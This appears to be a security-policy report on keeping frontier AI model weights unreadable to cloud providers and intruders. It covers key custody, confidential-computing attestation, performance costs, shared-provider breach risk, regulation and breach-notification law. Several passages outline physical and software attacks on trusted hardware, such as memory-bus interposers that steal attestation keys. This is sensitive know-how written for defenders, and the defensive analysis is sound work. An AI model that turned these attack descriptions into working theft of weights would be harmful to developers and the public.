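Weights kept unreadable to the provider should also be unreadable to an intruder who has taken over an honest provider's systems. In their white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls every machine, network and storage bucket outside the protected hardware.

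Access logs, network rules and approval schemes for staff can't keep weights unreadable to the provider, because they run on the provider's systems. Controls that can do so rely on a key that the provider doesn't have, or on hardware that it can't easily alter.

### Who holds the key

The options for keeping the key differ mainly in who can decrypt the files.

| Where the key is | Who can decrypt the weights | Does it work against a hostile provider? |
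|---|---|---|
| The provider creates and manages it | The provider's storage service | No |
| The developer manages it in the provider's key service | The same storage service, with the key service's permission | No |
| Outside the provider, but the provider's storage service can call it | The storage service, each time the developer's key service approves | Only until the first approval |
| Outside the provider, and the developer encrypts before uploading | Whichever machines the developer gives the key to | Yes in storage, but not once an ordinary rented server has the key |
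| Outside the provider, and released only to attested hardware | An approved program inside that hardware | Yes, if the hardware holds |

A customer-managed key protects weights from a hostile provider less than it may seem to. The provider can tell its own key service to decrypt the file without extracting the key, or ignore the instruction to switch the key off. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the same problem affects any key service that is protected only by software rules and controlled by someone other than the developer.

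Some providers let a developer keep an encryption key outside the provider's systems, so the storage service has to request its use. The developer can refuse these requests and keep its own log of them. However, after each approval the provider's service holds a usable key to that file, and a hostile provider could keep it. The arrangement is therefore much better at protecting an archived model that nobody opens than one that servers load every day.

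A developer that encrypts the weights itself and runs its own key service should log every decryption. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. That would be hard for a popular model, because its servers restart often.

The size of the weights also complicates encryption. AES-GCM, a common method, can safely encrypt only about 64 gibibytes in one operation, so a two-terabyte model has to be split into at least 30 pieces. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that developers are more likely to exceed such limits with weights than with most other data.

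### From an encrypted file to a running model

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights after a server decrypts them. NVIDIA publishes a reference design for running a proprietary model on hardware that its owner doesn't control, and it follows much the same sequence as the white paper. On a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, the steps are roughly these:

1. The developer writes a program that loads and runs the model, has it audited, and records a fingerprint of the finished version. The program contains no secrets, because the provider can read it.
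2. The developer encrypts the weights on its own machines and uploads them to ordinary cloud storage.
3. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. The GPU starts in a confidential mode that blocks outside access to its memory and disables debugging tools.
4. The virtual machine collects signed statements from the processor and the GPU about their firmware, software and settings. It includes a new public key and sends everything to the developer's key service.
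5. The key service checks the signatures, the versions and the program's fingerprint. If they are correct, it encrypts the decryption key with the new public key and sends it back. The provider's network carries this reply but can't read it.
6. The program decrypts the weights in the processor's protected memory and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own protected memory.
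7. If the model needs several GPUs, they exchange data over NVLink. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips encrypt this traffic. On the older Hopper servers, one customer gets the whole group of GPUs and treats the links between them as private.
8. At shutdown, the processor discards its memory key, and the GPU has to clear its memory before another customer uses it. When the developer retires a version of the program, it removes that version from the key service's approved list.

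Operators can easily forget to revoke approval for retired software versions. An attacker who finds a flaw in one could then start it on genuine hardware, pass every check and receive the key to the weights.

The fingerprint shows that the expected program is running, but not that the program is safe. It could contain a bug, or malicious code that someone added while building it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same source code separately and compare the results.

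According to the white paper, RAND's SL4 and SL5 require this hardware to resist physical attacks, run only audited and signed code, and generate and store the key to the weights internally. The last requirement means that the key service has to run inside protected hardware too. Some of these systems have no permanent storage, so the service may have to keep the key in memory and never shut down. If every copy lost power at once, the encrypted weights would be useless.

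An assessor can test the key service by sending it requests it should refuse. These should include requests from an ordinary server, a virtual machine in debugging mode, a retired version of the program and a machine with outdated firmware. The assessor should also try to change the release rules with a single administrator's account, because anyone who can edit the rules can in effect decrypt the weights.

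### Who vouches for the hardware

The machine signs each attestation statement with an internal key, and a certificate from the manufacturer authenticates that key. On the server described above, the manufacturers are Intel and NVIDIA. The developer can check both signatures without relying on the provider.

AWS designed the hardware in its Nitro servers and signs their statements itself, so Nitro can't protect a developer from AWS as a company, however well it restricts individual employees. A similar problem arises when a cloud provider checks the chipmaker's statement and issues its own token confirming the result. If a key service accepts that token, the developer is relying on the provider again, so the developer should check the chipmaker's signature directly.

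Several other parties could still expose the weights:

- The chipmakers and their suppliers could leave a flaw in the hardware or lose a signing key.
- The developer's own administrators could change the key service's rules.
- The authors of the software libraries inside the protected machine could introduce a vulnerability.
- On servers with several Blackwell GPUs, the provider runs the software that connects the GPUs to one another.

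*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examined that last dependency on a server with eight of NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B300 chips. A customer could verify the processor and the GPUs but not the connecting software, its settings or the routes it had programmed into the switches. Encrypting the NVLink traffic should limit what a hostile operator could read, but Yin and Wang did not test this.

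Some AI chips offer less protection than others. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Since November 2025, Google has offered a private AI service that runs on TPUs in what it describes as a sealed environment, but Google makes the chips, owns the buildings and operates the service. For accelerators with no protection of their own, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching the chip to a protected virtual machine, though they warn that this does not fully protect the weights. In this setup, the weights travel to the chip unencrypted. A developer that rents AWS's Trainium chips should ask whether AWS encrypts that connection.

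This is a particular problem for Anthropic, which Jang says trains and runs models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and AWS's Trainium and Inferentia chips. The weights need protection on every type of chip that holds them. If Anthropic protected a model perfectly on NVIDIA hardware but also ran it unprotected on TPUs, Google could still read that copy.

### What the protection costs

Two detailed studies from 2026 measured how much confidential computing slows Blackwell servers. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads on one server with eight B200 chips, with confidential computing on and then off. Yin and Wang made similar comparisons on B300 chips. All four researchers work for companies in the confidential computing business, but both studies report some large slowdowns.

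| Workload | Lost speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a large model on four or eight B200s, tuned software | About 1.5% on four, 3% on eight | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model on eight B200s, short answers | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving a small model on one B200, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving on one B300, standard software | 13–28%, depending on the model | Yin and Wang |
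| Training on eight B200s | Each step takes 11–13% longer, or 24% longer with one 8-bit number format | Asad and Grunseid |

With the protection on, the GPU still calculates at almost full speed. Most of the delay comes from moving data between the CPU and the GPU, or between GPUs. Standard serving software sends many small transfers in the background while the GPU works. The protection forces these transfers to run one at a time, which leaves the GPU idle.

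Much of the performance loss is avoidable. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss on one model by changing a single setting. A patch of about 30 lines recovered up to 92% at high load, but they lost access to the B300 server before they could repeat that test. Asad and Grunseid's patches reduced the loss on a single GPU to under 1%. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, NVIDIA claims 98% of normal performance. That looks achievable with tuned software, but it is a poor guide to what a developer will get before tuning.

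Loading a model also takes longer. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a model with 120 billion parameters using standard software, but only 8.4 seconds using a loader designed for the protected mode. Slow loading reduces capacity when servers fail or demand rises suddenly.

Google Cloud already offers confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA's older H100 chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). A developer should test its own models on one before deciding how much extra capacity to buy.

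### Training across many servers

The training figures are for a single server, while a frontier training run uses thousands of chips across many servers. Normally a network card reads GPU memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid found that the protected mode on Blackwell blocks this, so data sent between servers has to go through the CPU at both ends.

In one study, researchers measured about 10 gigabytes a second on the protected path between the processor and one GPU. Servers of this kind usually have a network connection of about 50 gigabytes a second for each GPU, so sending traffic between servers through the protected path could seriously slow a large training run. Yin and Wang reached 34 gigabytes a second by dividing transfers among several processes, which would reduce the slowdown. Neither study measured training across servers.

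NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, may change this. NVIDIA describes it as the first to extend the protection to a whole rack, which has 72 GPUs in the Vera Rubin NVL72. An NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026 also covered a way to protect several machines together. A developer should ask for measurements across many racks before planning a training run around these features.

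For now, a developer may have to train on ordinary servers and use confidential computing only to serve the model. The provider that hosts the training can then read the weights for weeks or months, but the copies served at other providers would still be protected. It therefore makes sense to train at as few sites as possible, with the provider the developer trusts most, and to use confidential computing wherever else the model runs.

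### Attacks by someone who can open the server

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on protected hardware. The attacks used a small device, fitted between a memory module and the server's main board, that lets an attacker watch or alter the encrypted data travelling between the processor and memory.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
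| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Readable data from Intel SGX, and a way to fake attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key from Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including some attestation keys |

SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. TEE.fail is the most relevant attack for AI developers because it works against DDR5 memory, which current GPU servers generally use. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it worked on fully updated machines. Earlier estimates put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, but a single employee can now afford it.

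All three attacks exploit a processor design that encrypts identical data the same way each time, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. This lets an attacker recognise patterns or replay old data. Changing the design would probably require new hardware.

None of the three attacks copied an AI model, but stealing an attestation key could be just as bad. TEE.fail used stolen keys to pass NVIDIA's attestation checks while running GPU workloads without the protection those checks are meant to confirm. A thief could fool a developer's key service in the same way and obtain the key that decrypts the weights.

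AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD does not plan any mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel doesn't plan any either, according to SC Media. This position is reasonable for a customer that trusts whoever guards the building, but it leaves a large gap for a developer that uses the hardware because it doesn't trust the provider, whose technicians can open the servers as part of their normal work.

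Software attacks on protected hardware are also possible, and a provider's administrators would be well placed to try them. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists several, including HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google found a flaw in how AMD's processors checked updates to their internal code, which could let an attacker load a malicious update. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, and a key service can refuse machines that don't have it, but the service has no equivalent check for a device hidden in a memory slot.

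The weights may be harder to reach once they are on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid say that GPU memory is encrypted, but Yin and Wang say that the hardware only blocks access to it and leaves the contents unencrypted. If Yin and Wang are right, someone who tapped that memory could read the weights. But the memory on these chips is in the same package as the GPU, so tapping it should be much harder than adding a device to a memory slot.

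A developer can make the physical attacks harder in several ways:

- The key service can accept only processors on a list of approved machines. A key stolen from a server that someone bought second-hand would then be useless, although a technician could still attack a server on the list.
- The developer can lock its servers in a separate room or cage, and keep the access records and camera footage itself.
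- Fitting the device normally requires switching the server off. If a server goes down without a matching repair record, the developer can take it off the approved list until someone it trusts has inspected it.
- The developer can inspect a random sample of servers for unexpected hardware, especially after repairs.

These measures should deter a technician working alone. They are weaker against the provider as a company, which could falsify repair records or build a hidden entrance to the room. A developer that wants to protect its weights from the provider's executives can't currently rely on confidential computing alone.

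### Which developers use it

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* said that the company was "researching and building" confidential computing, and gave the security of model weights as one of two main reasons. It didn't say that Anthropic already served Claude this way. Anthropic's summary of its ASL-3 protections, published a month earlier, mentioned limits on outgoing traffic and two-person authorisation but not confidential computing.

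Cohere sells protected hosting, and Apple, Google and Meta have built private AI clouds, mainly to protect users' data from the company that runs the service. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that the same design can protect weights, because the model can stay encrypted until it is inside the protected machines. The post gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such clouds by mid-2027.

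Chipmakers also see a market for this technology. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a product called Confidential Bare Metal to frontier model developers that want to run their models on other companies' infrastructure. The advertisement doesn't show who has bought it.

None of these statements shows that a frontier developer keeps its weights unreadable to the provider when it trains its main models or serves them from rented clouds. A developer might do this without announcing it, so an assessor has to ask. The developer should report what share of the servers holding the weights use the protection, for each provider and chip type. The assessor can compare those figures with the key service's log, which should contain a successful attestation for every server that loaded the model.

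### Owning the data centre instead

A developer that owns its data centre doesn't have to worry about a hostile provider. It employs the technicians and doesn't share the control plane or the identity system with other customers. It can also train across thousands of chips without the slowdown of confidential computing.

Owning the data centre doesn't remove the other risks. The developer still buys servers with the same management controllers and firmware, and has to find and fix their flaws itself. Hyperscalers also have far more experience in running secure data centres than most AI companies, so a developer that leaves the cloud might be easier to attack for several years. Claims of ownership also need checking, because one company may own the building, another the servers, and a third may employ the staff.

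RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running trained models at SL5, the highest security level, with strictly separated systems and devices that let data flow in only one direction. The critical parts would be as simple as possible, so that engineers could prove mathematically that they work as intended. RAND believes such sites could be built today with proven technology.

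These sites would have limited connections to the outside world, fixed software and very few visitors. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses. A company that updates its models every few weeks and serves millions of people would struggle to work this way. The proposal also covers only trained models, so a developer would have to train its models elsewhere.

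| Option | Main advantage | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rented servers with confidential computing | Quick to expand, and the provider's software can't read the weights | Someone with physical access; limited support for large training runs |
| The developer's own servers in a rented building | No shared control plane | The building's owner and its staff |
| The developer's own data centre | Control over the building, the staff and the network | The developer's own mistakes and insiders |
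| A purpose-built site of the kind RAND proposes | Designed to withstand the most capable states | Too restrictive for most commercial services |

Few developers can move all their work to their own buildings soon, because a large data centre takes years to plan and build. But the key management service and the master copy of the finished weights need only a few servers, so even a developer that rents every GPU can keep them in a locked room of its own.

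## Estimating exposure when developers share providers

Several frontier developers rent from the same few cloud providers, so a breach at one provider could expose more than one developer's weights. The size of that risk depends on which developers store weights with which providers, and public announcements only partly reveal this.

### Which provider holds whose weights

In April 2026, Claude was the only frontier model sold on all three of the largest clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Revenue Explodes to $30Bn as Enterprise Demand for Claude Triples*. That soon changed, as Microsoft's exclusive right to distribute OpenAI's models expired the same month. KSL's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* reports that OpenAI has since expanded to AWS and then to Google Cloud. Punto Informatico's *Nuovi modelli AI di OpenAI anche su Google Cloud* notes that Google's catalogue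 already offered Gemini and Claude, so one provider now sells the models of three rival developers.

The most convincing public evidence that a cloud provider holds a developer's weights is a statement that the model runs on the provider's machines. At AWS's 2026 re:Invent conference, for example, OpenAI said its models had been running on Bedrock for less than six months. A listing in a cloud's catalogue is weaker evidence, because the cloud may pass customers' requests to servers that the developer runs elsewhere. A signed contract is weaker still, because the weights may not have arrived yet. Anthropic's April agreement with Google and Broadcom is for chips that come online from 2027, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*.

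| Developer | Good evidence that weights are there | Contract, listing or plan only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, AWS | Google, which sells it computing capacity and offers its models in a private preview |
| Anthropic | AWS, Google | Microsoft, which sells Claude; SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda, which rent it NVIDIA chips |
| Google | Its own data centres, and those of some customers through Google Distributed Cloud | Unclear whether it also uses outside hosts |
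| Meta | Its own data centres | CoreWeave and Google, under deals from 2025 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Its own data centres; Microsoft, which announced in May 2025 that it would host Grok 3 | Oracle, under a deal from June 2025 |
| Mistral | AWS, where it released its Medium 3 model in May 2025 | Microsoft and Google, which it said would follow |

The entries for Meta, xAI and Mistral rely on announcements from 2025, so an assessor should recheck them. Meta and Mistral also publish the weights of some models, so an attacker can get those without compromising a provider.

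Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives the most detail on contracts. The company has committed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with AWS and $31 billion with Microsoft, according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Up to $86 billion more goes to two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* adds up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, with all the capacity due by December 2026. SpaceXAI is another competitor, since it develops the Grok models. The reported figures do not show what Anthropic runs on any of these providers' machines.

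An estimate based only on where a model is sold would miss much of the exposure. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most to research and development, which includes training new models (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Some of the machines used for research and development may never hold a finished model, but others will hold one before the public knows it exists.

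Developers also have commercial reasons to put weights on more cloud platforms. KSL reports that Amazon's and Google's platforms brought in 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Sensitive models are spreading to cloud platforms too. OpenAI now offers eligible AWS customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding exploitable software flaws.

### Two probabilities to keep apart

A developer mainly wants to know the chance that it loses its own weights through a provider in a given year. A government may care more about the chance that several developers lose theirs through the same event. A change that lowers one of these probabilities can raise the other.

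In a simple model, each provider has a 2% chance each year of a breach that exposes weights. Breaches at different providers are independent, and each one exposes every tenant's weights. The 2% is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rate.

If each provider has an independent 2% chance of a breach that exposes the weights, a developer that uses one provider has a 2% chance of having its weights stolen. With three providers, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, because a thief needs only one copy.

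The table applies this to three developers.

| Arrangement | A given developer loses its weights | At least one developer does | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses a different provider | 2% | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| All use the same provider | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| All use the same three providers | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Each uses three providers of its own | 5.9% | 16.6% | 0.02% |

The 0.0008% is the chance of three separate breaches in one year (0.02³). No single event could expose all three developers in that arrangement, but any breach exposes all of them when they use the same three providers.

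A developer's risk depends on how many cloud providers it uses. If developers share a provider, a single compromise could expose the weights of all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have been using more providers and sharing more of them.

The best arrangement depends on which harm matters most. If the main worry is that a criminal group obtains any frontier model, sharing a single provider looks best because it lowers the chance that at least one developer loses its weights. A second stolen model of similar ability would add less danger than the first. If a government wants its own companies to stay ahead of another country's, losing all three models at once could be far worse than losing one.

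The risk also accumulates over time. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon runs from May 2026 to April 2036. Over ten years, a constant annual risk of 2% produces a cumulative risk of 18%, and an annual risk of 5.9% produces a cumulative risk of 45%.

These figures are only as accurate as the assumed 2% yearly risk per provider. If that risk were 0.5%, using three providers would give a yearly risk of 1.5%, and if it were 10%, using three would give 27%. In each case, three providers carry roughly three times the risk of one, and that comparison is more reliable than any of the percentages.

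The lack of known thefts doesn't narrow the range much. Even if we knew that three hyperscalers had each gone five years without exposing any weights, the true rate could still be as high as 18% a year at the 95% confidence level.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Few breaches would expose every tenant. Storm-0558, for instance, apparently read only a small fraction of the mailboxes it could have opened. A developer can allow for this by multiplying the chance of a breach at each provider, *p*, by the chance that the breach exposes its own readable weights, *e*. Its total risk is then:

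1 − (1 − *p*₁*e*₁) × (1 − *p*₂*e*₂) × (1 − *p*₃*e*₃)

If a breach has a 25% chance of exposing any given tenant, independently of other tenants, the developer's own risk with three providers falls from 5.9% to 1.5%. The chance that a single breach exposes all three developers falls further, to 0.09%.

The second figure is probably too low for an intruder looking for AI models. Someone with a platform-wide key would try every developer on the platform, while a bribed technician might reach only one customer's servers. An assessor should estimate these two kinds of breach separately, because platform-wide breaches account for most of the shared risk.

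The developer has some control over *e*. If it encrypts its weights with a key held outside the provider, and only one breach in ten at that provider would then expose readable weights, the provider's share of the risk drops from 2% to 0.2%. Most developers could not reduce the risk as much by choosing a different provider.

Providers are not independent either, since they buy from many of the same suppliers. Several use NVIDIA's chips and container software, and AMI's management code runs on many makers' servers. If there is also a 0.5% yearly chance of a flaw that exposes weights at every provider at once, the risk to a developer with one provider rises only from 2% to 2.5%. But the chance that three developers on separate providers all lose their weights rises from 0.0008% to about 0.5%, more than 600 times as high, so even an unlikely common flaw removes most of the apparent benefit of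 separate providers.

A determined attacker can have the same effect without a shared flaw, because a state that decides to steal frontier models will probably try several providers in the same year.

Anthropic's use of three families of chips should reduce its exposure a little, because a flaw in NVIDIA's firmware would not affect Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPUs. But not every shared supplier matters for theft. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the listing document describes Anthropic's dependence on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as a significant vulnerability. The dangers the document lists, such as earthquakes and trade restrictions, would interrupt the supply of chips without giving anyone the weights.

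Providers also differ in security. Suppose two have a 0.5% chance of a breach and a third has a 5% chance. The average is still 2% and the total risk is still 5.9%, but most of it comes from the weakest provider. If the developer removed its weights from that provider, its risk would fall to about 1%.

The developer should therefore pay particular attention to the latest provider to join the list, and should estimate how much each new provider adds to its risk before sending it any weights. Anthropic's warning about providers of uneven security maturity does not show that any particular newcomer is weaker than a hyperscaler, and a small company with one product may have fewer systems to defend.

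### Arguments for concentrating and for spreading

A large provider can spread the cost of security over many customers, so it can afford to design its own servers, employ people to test its systems by attacking them, and replace old hardware early. Few small providers can match that. But size doesn't guarantee good security, as Microsoft's loss of a signing key to Storm-0558 showed.

Concentration also makes inspection easier. An inspector has three companies to examine if three developers share the same three providers, but nine if each developer uses three of its own, and will probably examine each of the nine less thoroughly. Every extra provider also adds administrators, technicians and copies of the weights.

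The main argument against concentration is that it makes the provider a more valuable target. In the model, three developers that share one provider each face a 2% risk, but a breach may be more likely when one intrusion can give an attacker all three developers' weights. If the risk tripled to 6%, each developer would be about as exposed as if it used three providers with a 2% risk each.

A developer with only one provider is also easier to pressure, and if it cannot leave, it is poorly placed to demand better security. Anthropic warns in its filing that the large clouds sell competing models and could favour them in pricing or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit.

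However, using several cloud providers gives a developer less bargaining power than it might expect. Most of Anthropic's cloud agreements cannot be cancelled, and it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft the agreed sums "regardless of actual usage", according to thezvi's quotation from the Journal. After a breach, Anthropic could move its weights elsewhere but would still owe the agreed sums.

On balance, a developer that wants to protect its newest model should keep readable copies with as few providers as its work allows, and choose those providers for their security. It can use other providers for older models or for research that doesn't need the finished weights. It can also keep an encrypted copy with another provider, and store the key elsewhere, so that it can move if it has to.

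OpenAI's plans for Google Cloud may show whether providers can serve a model without adding this much risk. kv.by's *В Google Cloud появятся новейшие ИИ-модели OpenAI* reports that OpenAI intends to add its models to Google's Confidential Compute service later. If the private preview runs on Google's ordinary servers, the weights will be readable there first.

### How financial regulators handle concentration

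Many banks also depend on the same few cloud providers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that this reliance could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). The EU and the UK now let financial regulators oversee the most important suppliers directly.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial companies keep registers of their technology contracts. Regulators use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The criteria include how hard a supplier would be to replace and how many companies rely on it (PayTechLaw, *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*). The first list of critical suppliers,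 from November 2025, has 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP.

The UK calls such suppliers critical third parties. The Treasury designated units of Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle from 13 July 2026, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others in November, according to Wraight's (2026) *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Regulators can require scenario tests, incident reports, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

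Neither list included OpenAI or Anthropic at the start of December 2026, but that may change. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, said at a Paris conference that month that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria, according to Portfolio's *Léptek a hatóságok a történelmi léptékű támadások után* (2026). The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI companies as banks use more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

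EU regulators also issued a statement on frontier AI in July 2026. They asked financial companies to manage the risks of these models but put no new legal duties on the AI providers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*.

Designation would protect model weights less than it might seem to. The UK regime covers only the systemic services that suppliers provide to the financial sector. A bank's use of Claude might qualify, but the cluster on which Anthropic trains the next Claude almost certainly wouldn't. The UK also designated European and British subsidiaries, while most of Anthropic's new capacity with Google will be in the United States. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, raise the same doubt about the US reach of the EU list, which includes some EU subsidiaries of American companies.

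The two regimes also deal mainly with outages rather than theft. Google's cloud failed for several hours in October 2026, and Microsoft's failed for a day in November. Using several providers is a sensible defence against such failures. Form3, a payments company on the UK list, runs its services on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails. But keeping model weights on several clouds gives a thief more places to steal them from. A regulator that applied the financial rules unchanged to AI developers could push them to keep more copies of their weights, which would increase the risk of theft.

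According to Portfolio, Denis Beau of the French central bank suggested at the Paris conference that regulators set mandatory deadlines for installing security updates. Such deadlines would help protect model weights as well as bank records if they covered firmware and management controllers.

The registers would be the most useful thing to copy. No public body is known to keep a list of which providers hold which developers' readable weights. Each developer could report this confidentially to a regulator for each model and region. The regulator could then see which provider's failure would expose the most developers and inspect that provider first. It would have to guard the register closely, since a thief could use it to choose which provider to attack.

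## Securing breach notification and audit rights

Even if a regulator kept a register of weights, a developer would still need to know when its own provider is breached. Many breach laws apply only when an incident exposes personal data, disrupts a service or matters to investors. An intruder could copy a finished model from a provider's storage without doing any of these, so the provider may have no legal duty to tell the developer about the theft.

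### What a provider has to report

Five sets of rules could apply to a large cloud provider. Those in the last two rows of the table were not yet in force in autumn 2026.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Who receives it, and when | Must the provider tell the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 (EU) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection authority, within 72 hours | Yes, without undue delay, if it handles the personal data for the developer |
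| NIS2 (EU) | A significant incident | A national authority or response team: a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 and a final report a month later | Only "where appropriate", if the incident is likely to affect the service |
| SEC Item 1.05 (US) | An incident that is material to a listed company's investors | The public, within four business days of the company deciding that it is material | No |
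| CIRCIA (US) | A substantial incident at a covered company | CISA, within 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | No |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | An incident that has or could have a significant impact | The regulator: a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 | Yes, if the incident is likely to have affected the developer |

If the intruder had also taken users' conversations, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would require the provider to tell the developer about those, and the developer would normally have to tell the authority. It is less clear whether the GDPR requires notice when only weights are stolen. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A developer could cite that opinion to demand notice, but it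 would be conceding that the GDPR applies to its weights, which brings many other duties.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, fits the theft better. The European Commission's 2024 rules for cloud providers treat an incident as significant if a suspected attacker compromises the confidentiality of data stored for the service, even if the data isn't personal and the service keeps running. But the report goes to the authority, and the provider could argue that it need not tell the customer because quietly copying a file has no effect on the service. The deadlines may also change. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes negotiations in early 2026 on a package meant to streamline incident reporting under several EU laws, including the GDPR and NIS2.

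The SEC, the US financial regulator, requires listed companies to disclose material incidents, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* predicts that this duty will continue alongside CIRCIA. The deadline runs from when the company decides an incident is material, which may be weeks after it found the intruder. The loss of one customer's files may never be material to a hyperscaler.

CIRCIA is a 2022 US law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). It will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The 16 covered sectors include information technology, and a substantial loss of confidentiality would be reportable, so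 the theft of a frontier model probably would be too. The scope may still differ from the 2024 proposal, because CISA was gathering comments at town halls as late as June (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). Even under a broad rule, the provider would report to CISA, and the developer would have to wait for someone to pass the report on.

Regulated companies in Britain don't currently have to tell customers that an incident has probably affected them, according to the UK government's *Incident reporting*. Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill* adds that they don't have to tell the regulator about an intruder who has got in but not yet disrupted anything. Someone quietly copying weights without causing disruption would therefore not trigger a report. Clause 16 of the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information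 Systems) Bill* (2025) would introduce a duty to notify customers for data centres, digital service providers and managed service providers.

ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expects the UK cyber bill to become law in late 2026 but to have little practical effect until about 2028. MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the government will consult on technical thresholds. These may determine whether the loss of one customer's model is significant enough to count. A developer based outside Britain should also check whether the final duty extends to it.

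### What a developer has to report

Frontier AI laws put duties on the developer, and none of the laws below requires a cloud company to tell its customer anything. They matter here because the developer can't report a theft that its provider hasn't told it about.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition includes the theft of model weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that learns of a theft before anyone has misused the model therefore doesn't have to report it under that part of the definition, even though a warning would help most at that point.

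New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The bill the legislature first passed covered a theft of weights if it gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, so older summaries may be out of date. A developer should check the definitions in the final text and in Illinois's SB 315 to see whether a theft counts before anyone is hurt.

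The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers theft more directly. Signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their most capable models, including the theft of weights, to the Commission's AI Office within five days of becoming aware of them, even if nobody is injured. Of these reporting duties, this one most clearly fits the example, but it binds only the companies that signed the code and starts only when the developer knows about the breach.

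So a provider that takes a month to tell its customer about a breach could delay the regulator's report by a month without breaking any of these developer rules. A developer that has signed the code should give its provider much less than five days to report one, because the developer needs some of that time to work out what happened.

### What the standard contracts promise

Large developers negotiate their own contracts with cloud providers and keep the terms confidential. The public terms apply to customers that don't negotiate, and they are probably the starting point for negotiations.

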